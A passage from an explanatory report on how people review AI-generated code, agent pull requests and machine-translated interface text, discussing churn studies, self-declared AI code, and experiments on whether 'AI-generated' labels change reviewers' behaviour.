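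One case in the thread shows that translation reviewers need to know the product as well as the language. Thunderbird, Mozilla's email program, had renamed "Junk" to "Spam" in its English interface, and a volunteer added a note about this to the English help article. The bot translated the note for Italian readers, although the change did not apply to the Italian interface. The Italian volunteer removed the note from the proposed translation. Someone fluent in Italian who had never used the Italian version of Thunderbird could have missed the error.

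Another volunteer suggested a special mark for text that the bot should not translate. The person who wrote the note asked how someone writing an English article would know to add one. That writer, like whoever wrote the "Cancel" label, knows what the sentence means in its original setting but may never see where it ends up.

Several volunteers wanted active language teams to be able to turn the bot off. One who had watched a recording of the call understood that Mozilla would not allow this. The volunteer proposed instead that people have seven days to translate an article before the bot did. In Mozilla's documented process, the bot still translates first.

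### From help articles to buttons and menus

The Mozilla dispute concerned help articles, where errors differ somewhat from errors on buttons. A reviewer can use an article's title and full sentences to work out what a word means, but a label may be a single word in a list. A reader confused by an instruction can also compare it with the program, while a user who sees a wrong button label may have nothing to compare it with.

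The approval rule applies more directly to interface text. If a software team publishes translated labels when no reviewer has responded within a week, some will reach users without any human review, however good the translation is. Mozilla is more cautious with interface terms, even in its help articles. In newly translated articles, its bot leaves menu and button names untranslated so that volunteers can match them to the words in the product. When the bot updates an article, it keeps the existing translations of those names.

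Mozilla translates the text of its programs on a separate platform called Pontoon. According to Mozilla's blog, the people in charge of a language there can request machine translation in advance, a choice the SUMO volunteers did not have.

Machine translation can fail on even a short phrase. In an example from Mozilla, Google's translation tool rendered "Firefox has your back" in Italian as "Firefox covers your shoulders". Any Italian speaker would probably find this odd, but an English-speaking programmer reviewing the Italian file has almost no chance of noticing. Reviewers may not know which translations to examine more closely. The *Summary of 2026.1 Gazpacho PTG Discussions* from OpenStack, an open-source project for running cloud services, notes that a common file format for translated software text has no official flag for machine translation.

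No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to give error rates for AI-translated interface text both before and after human review. Research on other kinds of text gives a rough idea of the work involved. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), native speakers reviewed machine-translated test material for language models and had to change 54.8% of the items that still failed an automated quality check after automated correction. The check had already flagged those items as doubtful, so this is not an overall error rate.

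The share of reviewed items that people edited also varied by language, from 35.2% in Odia to 82.0% in Punjabi. More editing did not necessarily mean more serious errors. Reviewers edited 60.3% of the Nepali items, yet Nepali had the highest share of translations judged valid, at 95.9%. Some of those edits presumably improved wording that was already acceptable, much as code reviewers often ask for clearer names without finding a bug.

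A useful study of interface text would have to separate these two kinds of correction. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests AI agents in Southeast Asian languages, offers one way to do this. Its native-speaking reviewers record a major issue only if a translation changes the intended action or result, or no longer matches a value the system accepts. By that standard, "Firefox covers your shoulders" is embarrassing but not a major issue, while "Stornieren" ("cancel") on the button that keeps the order would be a major issue.

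## Corrections developers made to generated code

Corrections are easier to study than careful reading because the project keeps each change with its date and message. A colleague who reads a generated label and finds nothing wrong may leave no record of the review. Even so, researchers can usually link a correction to an AI tool only if a developer names the tool.

### Twenty responses to earlier AI work

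Twenty of the admissions of AI use that Xiao and colleagues collected describe what a person did in response to earlier work by ChatGPT or Copilot.

| What the developer did | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Fixed a bug in generated code | 9 |
| Deleted generated comments | 2 |
| Reverted a commit made with ChatGPT's help | 1 |
| Disabled generated code by turning it into a comment | 1 |
| Removed and rewrote generated configuration or validation | 2 |
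| Restricted or excluded AI use, without naming a task | 5 |

The top four rows concern generated code and add up to 13. The five restrictions are rules about using AI and didn't correct anything. Excluding them leaves 15 cases in which someone changed or removed generated content. Two of these only deleted comments, which don't affect how a program runs.

Xiao and colleagues also sorted the mentions by purpose and counted 13 acknowledgements that a bug fix concerned AI-generated code. These are not the same 13 as the changes to generated code, only nine of which were bug fixes. The paper does not explain the difference between nine and 13, and adding the categories together would probably count some fixes twice.

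One of the bug fixes comes from Cratis, an Aksio Insurtech project. In the commit message, the developer admitted to having been "a bit hasty on previous release" and attributed this to "trust in GitHub Copilot", which had helped generate the code. The wording implies that the bug had already gone out in a release, and so had got past the developer's own check and any later review or test. Xiao and colleagues do not describe the bug or report who noticed it.

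This is a rare case of a developer diagnosing their own automation bias. However, they made the diagnosis afterward, and haste alone may explain the bug, since people in a hurry also released bugs before Copilot existed.

The second example comes from Next.js, a framework for building websites. Copilot had helped write a validation schema, a set of rules for checking that data has the right form, such as that a port number is a number. A developer then opened a pull request to replace an earlier pull request that "heavily relies on GitHub Copilot (which makes the progress slow and tedious)". According to Xiao and colleagues, the developer removed the generated schema and wrote a new one by hand.

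The quoted complaint is about speed and doesn't mention a wrong rule. Since the new pull request replaced the old one, the generated schema had probably not entered the project. If so, the schema was corrected before the merge, and no reviewer had missed anything.

In a Java file about the shapes of portals, a developer commented out Copilot's faulty lines and added, "do not trust GitHub Copilot. It may use z as up axis". 3D programs differ in which axis points up, and code that follows the wrong convention still compiles, so a reviewer who did not know the project's convention could easily have approved it.

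### What a fix shows about earlier checks

A corrective edit is good evidence that somebody found a problem in the generated code or at least disliked it. An edit made after the merge is also evidence that the author and any reviewer missed the problem or let it pass, so it can reflect both a failure of review and a success of later oversight.

Suppose a customer at level 2 complains to the shop about a missing discount, and the developer corrects the condition that afternoon. The project's history will then contain a quick human correction, although the customer found the fault and the colleague who approved the original change missed it.

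A low number of corrections is just as hard to interpret. Reviewers may have caught the faults before the merge, or nobody may have looked for them since. Dividing the nine bug fixes by the 105 mentions of code generation that Xiao and colleagues found would not give a failure rate, because developers may not mention Copilot consistently. One may credit it when adding a function but not when fixing that function, and another may mention it only when something goes wrong.

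### Measuring how soon code changes again

Code churn can help find corrections that nobody labelled. Xiao and colleagues define a commit's churn as the share of lines it added or modified that developers change again within 14 days. They also calculate churn for files.

Suppose a commit changes 200 lines in four files, and over the next two weeks developers change 30 of those lines again, all in one file. Line churn is 30/200, or 15%. File churn is 1/4, or 25%, and it would be the same if they had changed only one line in that file.

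In January 2024, GitClear, a company that sells software for analysing developers' work, brought churn into the argument about AI tools with its report *Coding on Copilot*. Harding and Kloster (2024) examined 153 million changed lines and reported that churn rose from 3.3% in 2020 to 3.6% in 2021, 4.0% in 2022 and 5.5% in 2023. They projected 7.1% for 2024. They described churned code as incomplete or erroneous when its author first submitted it, and saw "downward pressure on code quality".

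Their evidence that AI caused the rise was thin. They compared calendar years and did not separate generated lines from handwritten ones. They reported a correlation of 0.98 between churn and Copilot use, but the levels of use were assumptions: none in 2021, 5–10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023. Almost anything that grew over those years would correlate strongly with churn. For the 2024 projection, they had an OpenAI model fit a curve to the yearly figures. (Xiao and colleagues cite the report for a rise from 4.5% in 2023 to 5.7% in 2024, which does not match the figures in it.)

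Xiao and colleagues tested the claim on 151 projects that admitted using AI and did not prohibit or discourage it. They treated each project's first mention of ChatGPT or Copilot as its adoption date and compared the 360 days before it with the 360 days after. This is better than using one date for every project, although developers may have used the tools for months before mentioning them.

| Result | File churn | Line churn |
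|---|---|---|
| Average over all commits, before | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Average over all commits, after | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Projects with significantly lower churn afterwards | 89 of 151 | 87 of 151 |
| Projects with significantly higher churn afterwards | 30 of 151 | 33 of 151 |
| Projects with no significant break at the first mention | 123 of 149 | 119 of 149 |

The last row comes from a regression discontinuity analysis, which fits a trend to each project's churn and looks for a break at the first mention of an AI tool. Most projects had no significant break. Xiao and colleagues' statement that churn did not change significantly in most projects can only refer to this test, because the plain before-and-after comparison showed a significant difference, usually a decrease, in about four-fifths of them.

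The two results are compatible. If churn was already drifting down as a project matured, its average would be lower in the second year even without a break between the years. The break test may also have missed small effects in projects with few commits. The breaks it did find went in both directions, with file churn rising in 15 of 26 projects and line churn rising in 15 of 30.

Average line churn before adoption was four times average file churn. This is puzzling because in a commit that touches one file, file churn can't be lower than line churn, since a single changed line counts the whole file. A few heavily edited files in large commits could produce this pattern, but the paper doesn't discuss it. The averages for line churn are also far above the 3–6% of lines that GitClear reported. Part of the reason may be that Xiao and colleagues averaged over commits, so a one-line commit counted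 as much as a thousand-line one.

The direction of change in churn is more useful than the levels, and it is not evidence of a general rise. However, the 151 projects are a selective group, and their churn figures cover all their code, not just AI-generated code.

### Why low churn does not mean correct code

Suppose the 200-line commit contains the discount rule that skips level 2. The fault adds nothing to churn if nobody notices it for a month, but if a customer complains the next day, the repair raises churn even though it improves the shop. The invented customer reviews in the shoe-shop experiment would also have added no churn if the participants had published them and left them unchanged.

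Churn also includes edits unrelated to faults, such as choosing clearer names or continuing planned work in the same file. When a project slows down, churn tends to fall because developers make fewer edits of any kind within 14 days.

Xiao and colleagues cite a more direct measurement by Grewal and colleagues, who traced code from ChatGPT into GitHub projects. Developers had used about 54% of the generated lines and later modified 2.5% of those. This measurement avoids mixing generated and handwritten code, but the unmodified lines may have been correct, or nobody may have examined them since.

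GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* summarises its research from January 2026, in which heavy AI users produced nine times as much churn as non-users but also four to ten times as much durable code. Their churn per unit of durable code was therefore 0.9 to 2.25 times that of non-users. GitClear adds that the productivity gap partly reflects which developers use AI most.

LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reported that the company then took part in a study of 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. The study found less code reuse than before AI tools, but Harding told LeadDev he was encouraged that churn had risen "only somewhat".

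### Edits that developers mention beside the code

Developers also record corrections in comments next to the generated code. Kashif, Liang and Tahir (2025), in *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code*, collected 613 files from 586 GitHub repositories in which developers had declared in a comment that an AI tool wrote some of the code. In 48 of these files (8%), developers noted that a person had modified the code. In another 62 (10%), they warned of possible errors and asked for more testing or improvement.

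Some of the 48 changes adapted working code to the project's needs rather than correcting faults. One clear correction was to a maze-building function that Copilot had generated for a game. The developer explained that the result "did not actually make a maze" because a loop lacked a "break", the instruction that ends it early, then repaired the function and changed it to guarantee a path from start to finish.

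The maze developer had an easier job than the reviewers who had to find the missing "break" that Fregnan and colleagues planted. Anyone who ran the maze function could see that the picture wasn't a maze, but the missing "break" produced a wrong shipping cost for British orders, which is hard to recognize as wrong just by looking at the number.

The maze comment also records a kind of check that commit histories often miss. If a developer fixes generated code before committing it, the history shows only the corrected version. Here the comment described the earlier fault, but many developers would have seen no reason to write one.

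Kashif and colleagues' survey suggests that such omissions are common. Of 111 developers who used AI-generated code, 26 (23.4%) never declared it and 70 (63.1%) sometimes declared it. Thirteen gave heavy editing as a reason for not declaring it. One developer considered such code original work because it was "thoroughly understood, tested and, many times, radically changed before being committed".

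If these answers are typical, the generated code that people correct most is the least likely to be labeled as AI-generated. Studies of self-admitted AI use would then undercount the corrections developers make before committing and the faults they catch in the process. The survey can't show how large the undercount is, because it relied partly on the researchers' own contacts and nobody checked the respondents' code. Respondents may also overestimate how thoroughly they edit.

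### Fixes left for later

Al Mujahid and Imran studied 81 comments recording corrections that developers had postponed. They examined the doubts expressed in the comments and classified the work that remained.

| Outstanding work | Comments |
|---|---|
| Improve a poor or temporary design | 33 |
| Finish incomplete code | 17 |
| Test the code, or complete its tests | 17 |
| Fix a known defect | 11 |
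| Correct or add documentation | 3 |

In 22 of the 81 comments, developers blamed generated code for a problem. One wrote, "Does not work. It's just generated from ChatGPT", and another left a reminder to remove unnecessary methods from a generated file. In 19 comments, the tool was part of the fix, for example by supplying tests that the developer still meant to try. The role of AI was unclear in six comments, and the remaining 34 expressed the uncertainty described earlier.

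At least one developer had already made a partial repair. ChatGPT had suggested a command that crashed the program, so the developer added a condition to prevent the crash and left a note expressing doubt that the change was right.

Testing accounts for 21% of the comments, compared with 2% in an older study of such notes that did not look specifically at AI. Al Mujahid and Imran take this as a sign that generated code often enters projects before anyone has verified it. This is plausible, but there are only 17 testing comments. Their breakdown of AI's role by type of work also contains an error, since it assigns 21 testing comments to just two of the roles. Nor can the comments show whether anyone did the work. Developers normally delete a "TODO" when they fix the code, so the surviving notes overrepresent unfinished work.

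### Corrections to agents' pull requests

In most of the corrections so far, a person had pasted in or accepted a tool's suggestion. A coding agent can carry out a whole task and open the pull request itself, which gives people a clearer point to intervene.

*Behind Agentic Pull Requests* (Khelifi, Ouni and Khemaja, 2026) used AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests, and found human intervention in 52% of the agents' pull requests and 84% of those written by people. When people intervened in an agent's pull request, the work took longer and involved more churn.

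Khelifi and colleagues sorted the interventions into 42 actions at four levels. Guidance, such as restricting what the agent did or enforcing the project's conventions, made up 58% of interventions. Decisions made up 21%, direct changes to the code 17% and operational steps about 4%. These figures don't show what share of pull requests people edited.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) gives an example of guidance. An agent had changed some documentation on evaluating data, and a reviewer pointed out that people more commonly used a different function, which already existed elsewhere in the project. The reviewer left the edit to someone else. If an agent makes such an edit, the history shows it as the agent's work, so a count of human edits would miss a correction that began with a person.

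It would also miss corrections made before the pull request existed. Farrag notes that many agents' pull requests come from the account of a developer who often works in the repository. That developer may already have rejected earlier attempts on their own computer. These unseen rejections could explain part of the gap between 52% and 84%, but people may also be merging agents' work without looking closely.

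*Silent Reliance or Diligent Review* covers 212,297 pull requests from 12 agents and reports that people merged 73.9% without modification. It interprets this as a sign of "silent reliance", but a reviewer who reads a pull request carefully and finds nothing wrong would also leave it unmodified. The median time to a first human response, 0.2 hours (12 minutes), suggests silent reliance more strongly, although 12 minutes is enough time to review a two-line change.

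Developers revise agents' work for reasons similar to those for revising anyone's. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined pull requests created with Claude Code. According to Farrag, the revisions were mainly for bug fixes, documentation and project-specific standards. Cynthia (2026) found that developers who modified agents' pull requests commonly restructured the code. A high rate of human edits would therefore not by itself mean that agents' code was full of bugs.

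Documentation is the closest of these cases to interface text, since a compiler can't check the meaning of either. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026) found that people deleted nothing from 34.5% of the files in which agents changed documentation. In 85.7% of files, the agent added at least as many lines as people deleted. That is a lenient measure of how much text people kept, because it would count a file even if people had deleted 90 of the agent's 100 new lines. In the files where the agent added more lines than people deleted, however, a median of 98.7% of the added lines remained.

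The study did not count lines that people added or modified, or examine what reviewers wrote. It also did not check whether the surviving text was accurate. A wrong instruction can remain in a help file until a reader follows it and reports the problem.

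## Does an "AI-generated" label change how reviewers behave?

A developer who writes "Copilot generated this function" in a commit message tells the reviewer where the code came from before the review starts. The reviewer may then read the function more closely, think less of the developer, or review it as usual. Researchers have tested this by showing people identical code with and without a statement that AI had produced it, so that any difference in behaviour comes from the statement.

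### Where 32 reviewers looked

Khojah and colleagues recruited 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations in two European countries, with an average of seven years in the industry. The invitation described a study of code review and did not mention AI. The researchers then asked participants to imagine working for a company that let developers generate code with an internal chatbot, CodeForgeAI, as long as they labelled it. Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, presented as pull requests, with up to ten minutes for each.

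CodeForgeAI did not exist, and people had written all of the code. The researchers took it from pre-October 2021 versions of two popular open-source projects and added faults. They labelled each of seven passages as AI-generated for half of the participants. The label was a comment above the passage with the tool's name, a date and time, and the prompt that the developer had supposedly typed. The code editor also highlighted the passage.

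An eye tracker recorded the reviewers' fixations and saccades. A fixation is a stop of more than 200 milliseconds, and the total length of the fixations on a passage shows how long a reviewer spent taking it in. Saccades are the jumps the eyes make between stops. People make short jumps when they work through code in detail and long ones when they skim, so Khojah and colleagues used the length of the jumps to measure thoroughness.

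Participants looked longer at labelled code. They spent about five seconds more on a six-line passage with nested conditions when it had a label; the passage took about 15 seconds on average. On a 25-line passage, they spent about 15 seconds, or 60%, more. They spent about the same time on very short or simple passages with or without a label. The label's estimated effect was 0.33 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.56, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

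The 60% figure is less reliable because it is the largest difference among seven passages, and the estimates for single passages were imprecise. Khojah and colleagues attribute the extra time more to complexity than to length. Some participants' comments fit this explanation. For example, a game developer said that odd, complicated code from a person probably had a purpose, whereas the same code from an AI tool immediately looked strange. But the passage with the largest difference was both long and complex, and seven passages are too few to separate the effects of length and complexity.

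The label had no detectable effect on the length of the jumps (estimate 0.01, interval −0.07 to 0.10). Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants reviewed labelled code for longer but no more thoroughly. Their conclusion depends on a narrow definition of thoroughness. A reviewer who read every labelled line twice would spend twice as long on the code while making jumps of the same length, and most people would call that a more thorough review.

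It is also unclear whether the extra time was useful. The files contained faults such as a wrong variable or function call, but the researchers did not score whether participants found them, and told them so. An older eye-tracking study that they cite found a correlation between the time people spent looking at buggy code and the number of bugs they found, but this could be because people keep looking at a bug after they notice it.

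Besides naming an AI tool, the label highlighted the passage, which drew attention to it, and included the prompt, which gave reviewers something to compare with the code. Participants might have looked just as long at a highlighted passage labeled with a colleague's name and a note on what the code was meant to do. The experiment didn't test this, so some of the extra time may have been unrelated to AI.

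### The same label, different reviews

In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 participants said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. One explained, "Pretty soon, I just decided that it's all code." But this group tended to take a quick extra look at the prompt or the labelled passage, apparently without planning to. Others said they had reviewed labelled code more thoroughly, although the length of their jumps did not reflect this. Reviewers' accounts of their own attention are therefore only a rough guide to what they do.

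The other 12 changed their criteria, though not all in the same way. A test manager believed AI tools get the logic right more often than people do, so he or she mainly looked for poor quality in labelled code. A software developer with two years' experience thought generated code could pass its tests "but still be logically wrong", and concentrated on the logic. If both had reviewed the shop's discount rule with an AI label, the developer would probably have had a better chance of noticing that customers at level 2 got no discount.

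Fourteen participants used the prompt. Five treated it as a requirement, looking back and forth between prompt and code to check that the code did what the developer had asked for. Seven used it as documentation, reading it first to learn what the code was for, and two did both. In one labelled function, the prompt asked for a conversion from Celsius to kelvin, but the description inside the code said "Fahrenheit". Reading the prompt alongside the code makes such a mismatch easier to spot.

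Comparing the code with the prompt won't reveal a mistake in the prompt. Suppose the shop's developer had asked the tool to "give members above level 2 a discount". The generated condition, "greater than 2", would match the prompt, and a reviewer who treated the prompt as the requirement would approve it. To catch the mistake, the reviewer needs the shop's actual rule, which also gives level 2 members the discount.

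### An AI label and a job title at Microsoft

A label may also affect what reviewers think of the person who submitted the code. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 447 software engineers at Microsoft in October and November 2025. Each engineer reviewed the same four code snippets, which gave 1,788 reviews. Three snippets contained two or four seeded bugs each. The fourth, a noughts-and-crosses game that an AI tool had generated, contained none.

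Every snippet had an invented author, either a Level 1 engineer (junior) or a Principal Engineer (senior). The commit message ended with "AI was used to assist with code generation" or "No AI was used in generating the code." The researchers assigned the grade and the AI statement at random, and each participant saw one snippet for each combination. After each review, participants rated the code and its author.

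Butler and colleagues combined four ratings of the author into a competence score. Disclosing AI use changed the score by −0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.130 to 0.061. That interval is compatible with no effect or a small penalty, but not with a large one. Disclosure also had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or on the number of comments reviewers left.

The job title did affect ratings. Participants rated authors with the senior title 0.178 higher for competence and their code 0.148 higher, although the code was identical. They also rated the same code as less secure when it was attributed to a junior engineer. The title made no difference to the number of comments.

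(As the published formula is written, the −0.034 applies strictly to junior authors and the 0.178 to authors who hadn't used AI. This matters little, because neither effect measurably depended on the other label.)

The result for AI use has a serious weakness because participants had to notice one sentence in the commit message, and the researchers never asked whether they had. In the optional feedback that participants wrote after each review, the researchers found mentions of AI in 28 of 238 responses when the author had disclosed using it, and in 7 of 236 when the author had not. Some participants had clearly read the sentence. The others may have read it without commenting on it, or they may have missed it. If they missed it, the experiment would have understated any penalty.

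The seniority label was harder to miss. It appeared with the author's name and picture in a header that stayed on the screen, and the first question after each review asked for the author's level. Participants therefore had to think about seniority just before they rated the code, but nothing prompted them to think about AI. The experiment is good evidence that a job title can bias a review, but it doesn't show that a title matters more than AI use when both are equally prominent.

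Only 48.1% of answers to the question about the author's level matched the level shown. Butler and colleagues suspect that many participants thought the question asked what level the code suggested, since their answers followed their ratings of the code quite closely. This is plausible, and one person in a pilot had read the question that way. Some of the wrong answers could also have come from people who paid little attention to the information about the author.

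There are other signs of light reviewing. Comments were optional at first, but some participants left none, even on snippets with seeded bugs, so the researchers required later participants to leave at least one. They counted the comments but did not report how many bugs participants identified in them. The experiment therefore measures opinions about code and authors, but not the share of bugs that reviewers caught.

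A better opinion of the author could still lower the catch rate if it makes reviewers less careful. Some participants in the eye-tracking experiment said they reviewed pull requests from familiar or more senior colleagues less thoroughly. If they do, a senior developer's generated code may get less scrutiny than a junior's, whether or not it is labeled as AI-generated.

### Why engineers elsewhere marked AI users down

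An earlier experiment at another technology company did find a penalty for using AI. Acar, Gai and colleagues asked 1,026 engineers to evaluate the same piece of Python code, which another engineer had supposedly written either with or without AI (*Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, 2025). Participants who thought the engineer had used AI rated that engineer's competence 9% lower on average.

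The competence penalty for using AI was larger for women and older workers. LeadDev's *Are you paying the AI competence penalty?* (2025) reports a penalty of 6% for men and 13% for women. Men who did not use AI penalised women who used it 26% more harshly than they penalised men who used it.

Butler and colleagues suggest familiarity with AI as one explanation for the difference. The penalty at the other company came entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. They rated AI users 0.46 standard deviations lower, while the gap among reviewers who had adopted AI was 0.02. According to the *Harvard Business Review* article of the same name (2025), only 41% of that company's engineers had tried its AI coding assistant a year after launch. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants used AI to generate code at least occasionally.

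This explanation makes sense, because someone who uses Copilot every day has little reason to see it as a sign of incompetence in a colleague. But the evidence for it is indirect. The engineers at the other company chose whether to use AI, so adopters and non-adopters may have differed in other ways, such as age or team. In the Microsoft experiment, only about ten of the 447 participants never generated code with AI, too few for a useful comparison. Microsoft also sells an AI coding assistant, and its engineers may be unusually comfortable with such tools.

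Research outside programming gives some reason to doubt that the penalty will disappear as people get used to AI. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments on tasks ranging from analytics to creative writing and found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, even if they had used it only for proofreading. According to Butler and colleagues, the loss of trust was smaller among people with a favourable view of technology but did not disappear.

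A second possible explanation is that the Microsoft reviewers were judging a named person who had used a tool. In a 2020 experiment, before large language models were common in programming, Huang and colleagues had participants review patches (small changes to code) that supposedly came from a man, a woman or a machine. The machine worked alone, and no person was answerable for its patches. Participants rejected the machine's patches more often and acknowledged a bias against machines about three times as strong as their gender bias. In another 2020 experiment, by Bertram and colleagues, reviewers looked less at the code and more at its tests when they believed a machine had produced the patch.

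Having a named human author could therefore explain why the results at Microsoft differ from Huang and colleagues'. It cannot explain the difference between the two companies, because Acar and colleagues' participants also judged a human engineer who had used AI. Schilke and Reimann's argument even suggests that a named author would have the opposite effect, because people have less trust in a person who admits to using AI than in an AI system that does the same task alone. Familiarity is a more convincing explanation for the difference between the companies, although the result could also have occurred because many Microsoft engineers overlooked the sentence disclosing AI use.

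### What reviewers say they want

Experiments like these provide little evidence about what reviewers would like authors to provide with generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries about this. About 78% had reviewed at least ten pull requests that they considered substantially AI-generated. A companion paper, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), examines trust and evidence. Both papers appeared in October 2026, kept 239 of 261 responses and cite the same ethics approval. They almost certainly report the same survey, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

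Respondents imagined a change that had passed its automated tests and said how likely they were to accept it without asking for more explanation. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Type of change | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clean-up | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Extra tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
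| Restructuring meant to leave behaviour unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The largest gap is for restructured code. Restructuring is supposed to leave the program's behavior unchanged, but automated tests can only partly confirm this. About half of the respondents would trust a human author on what the tests can't confirm. The gaps for security and complex features are small mainly because respondents wanted an explanation regardless of who or what wrote the code.

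Two-thirds of survey respondents would probably accept generated documentation without further explanation once the tests had passed, but those tests can't show whether the documentation is accurate. The survey did not ask about interface text.

The survey's design probably exaggerated these gaps. Respondents always answered about human authors first and AI authors second, on the same page. People who see two such questions together may look for a difference or guess that the researchers expect one. The wording of the AI question also put more emphasis on explanation from a human. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* acknowledges both problems and describes the gaps as upper bounds on the effect of AI authorship alone. However, the order could also have narrowed the gaps if some respondents wanted to appear consistent. Asking half of them about AI first would have helped show which happened.

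The same order affects the answers on evidence. Rahman and colleagues asked what most often convinces reviewers that they have checked a change enough to approve it. For human authors, 41.0% chose tests of the risky behaviour, compared with 23.8% for AI authors. The share who relied on thinking through all the critical cases themselves was 28.5% for human authors and 55.2% for AI authors.

When checking difficult logic, 65.0% of respondents said they would run or inspect the tests for an AI-generated change, compared with 52.1% for a human-written one. But they were less willing to approve a generated change based on tests alone. One reason they gave was that generated tests can be superficial. If an AI tool had written both the discount rule and its tests, it might have tested levels 3 and 5, and both tests would have passed.

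Reviewers were also stricter with AI-generated changes when they had doubts they could not resolve in time. While 19.4% would block a human author's change until someone resolved the doubt, 43.9% would block an AI-generated one. Only 5.5% would approve the AI-generated change and note the doubt, compared with 19.8% for a human author's change.

Respondents then chose the information they would most like to have at the start of a review. A clear statement of the change's purpose and constraints was the most common choice for both human-written and AI-generated changes, although fewer chose it for generated changes (47.7%, compared with 70.3%). More respondents chose a summary of what AI had generated and what a person had edited for generated changes (35.6%) than for human-written ones (11.7%). The same was true of a statement by the submitter that they could explain and maintain the change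 (33.9%, compared with 16.3%). Unclear ownership was twice as common a reason to pause the review of a generated change as of a human-written one, while missing or weak tests were about equally common for both.

Some respondents asked for evidence suited to the particular change. One wanted screen-reader test results for generated accessibility changes, which could have exposed the image descriptions that participants in Mowar and colleagues' study left blank. Another would require "product or legal approval" for generated wording in sensitive areas. The people giving that approval may know that a discount has conditions or that a new shoe has no customer reviews yet.

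These answers describe standards, which people do not always follow when they have a queue of pull requests to review. The answers also vary with the situation. Only 19.2% of the survey's respondents said they apply the same criteria to all pull requests before starting a review, whereas 20 of the 32 people in the eye-tracking experiment said their criteria had not changed. Those 32 had just reviewed files with a few labelled passages, while the survey asked about pull requests that AI had largely produced.

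### Whether to tell the reviewer

Adding only "AI-generated" to a commit message is unlikely to help reviewers much. They may look longer at the complicated parts, but they may also look for the wrong kind of problem. Neither main experiment measured whether the label helps reviewers find faults. Singh and colleagues did measure whether decisions were correct, and found no clear effect of an AI label. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* calls disclosure alone "too weak".

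In a more encouraging experiment, Tang and colleagues asked 28 students to check and repair code from Copilot and told only some of them where it came from. Rahman and colleagues report that the students who knew the source did more of some kinds of checking and performed better. However, the students were repairing the code themselves, which takes closer involvement than approving someone else's change.

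The label is more useful if the author adds what she has and hasn't checked. The developer of the discount could direct the reviewer almost straight to the fault by writing, "Copilot wrote the condition. I tried levels 3 and 5 but no others. Please check the limits against the rule for levels 2 to 4." For generated interface labels, the author could list the ones she had read on the running page and ask a colleague to open the rest. The survey's respondents say they want this kind of information, but no experiment described here has tested whether it raises the catch rate. The second reviews in Braz and colleagues' experiment suggest that a pointer helps with some faults much more than with others.

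Disclosure can also delay a review. In the survey, 13.4% said they now review AI-authored pull requests last, and 64.9% said a vague or generic AI-written description makes them more likely to postpone or skip one. So a developer who has used AI for the code would do well to write the description themselves, or at least edit it until it explains the specific change.

The social penalty for disclosing AI use depends on where the developer works. The Microsoft experiment suggests that disclosure brings little or no penalty in a team where nearly everyone uses AI. In a team where few people do, colleagues may think less of the developer, and Acar and colleagues' evidence suggests the penalty would be larger for women and older developers. HR Reporter's *'Competence penalty'* describes how the fear of seeming less capable can keep employees from using new tools. The same fear could easily keep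 those who do use them from saying so. A team can reduce the problem by asking every author for a short statement on AI use, so that making one does not single anybody out. Some projects already require disclosure, which takes the decision away from the individual.

Not disclosing that AI wrote the code can also weaken the review. When checking difficult logic from a human author, 52.6% of the survey's respondents said they sometimes rely on trust in the author's reasoning. Only 15.0% said they would trust an AI tool's output because the tests passed. The two options differ in wording as well as in author, but the first matters more here. A reviewer who doesn't know that Copilot wrote the discount condition may assume that the author worked out the limits herself, and so skip the check that would have found the mistake.

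## Do reviewers reject wrong code?

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers reject wrong code. They asked 385 participants to review a set of changes that included a proposed revision, which is replacement code suggested in answer to a reviewer's comment and which a developer on GitHub can accept with one click. Some revisions were correct and others were wrong. The code was either simple or complex, and a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI tool.

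Participants could err by accepting an incorrect revision or rejecting a correct one. They accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, and there was no clear sign that it mattered more in complex code. The abstract gives no acceptance rates for correct or incorrect revisions, so the size of the complexity effect is unclear.

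The result for the label does not rule out a modest effect. With two equal groups and acceptance rates near 50%, an experiment of this size has only about an even chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points. The participants also had an easier job than most reviewers in one respect, because the suggestion showed them which lines to judge, while an ordinary reviewer has to find the suspicious lines first.

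Developers reject some wrong suggestions at work. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined a sample of AI reviewers' code suggestions that developers had not adopted. The most common reason, in 28.7% of cases, was that the suggested code was incorrect. The sample excluded adopted suggestions, so this figure doesn't measure how many wrong ones developers accepted.

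Few experiments directly test peer review of generated code. In most of the relevant ones, participants instead judge something smaller than a code change, review handwritten code, or check code they have just generated themselves.

### Half of the wrong assertions got through

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged assertions that a language model had written. It gives separate results for correct and incorrect assertions. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a condition is true at that point in the program and normally stops the program if it is false. In the online shop, an assertion might check that no discount exceeds 25%.

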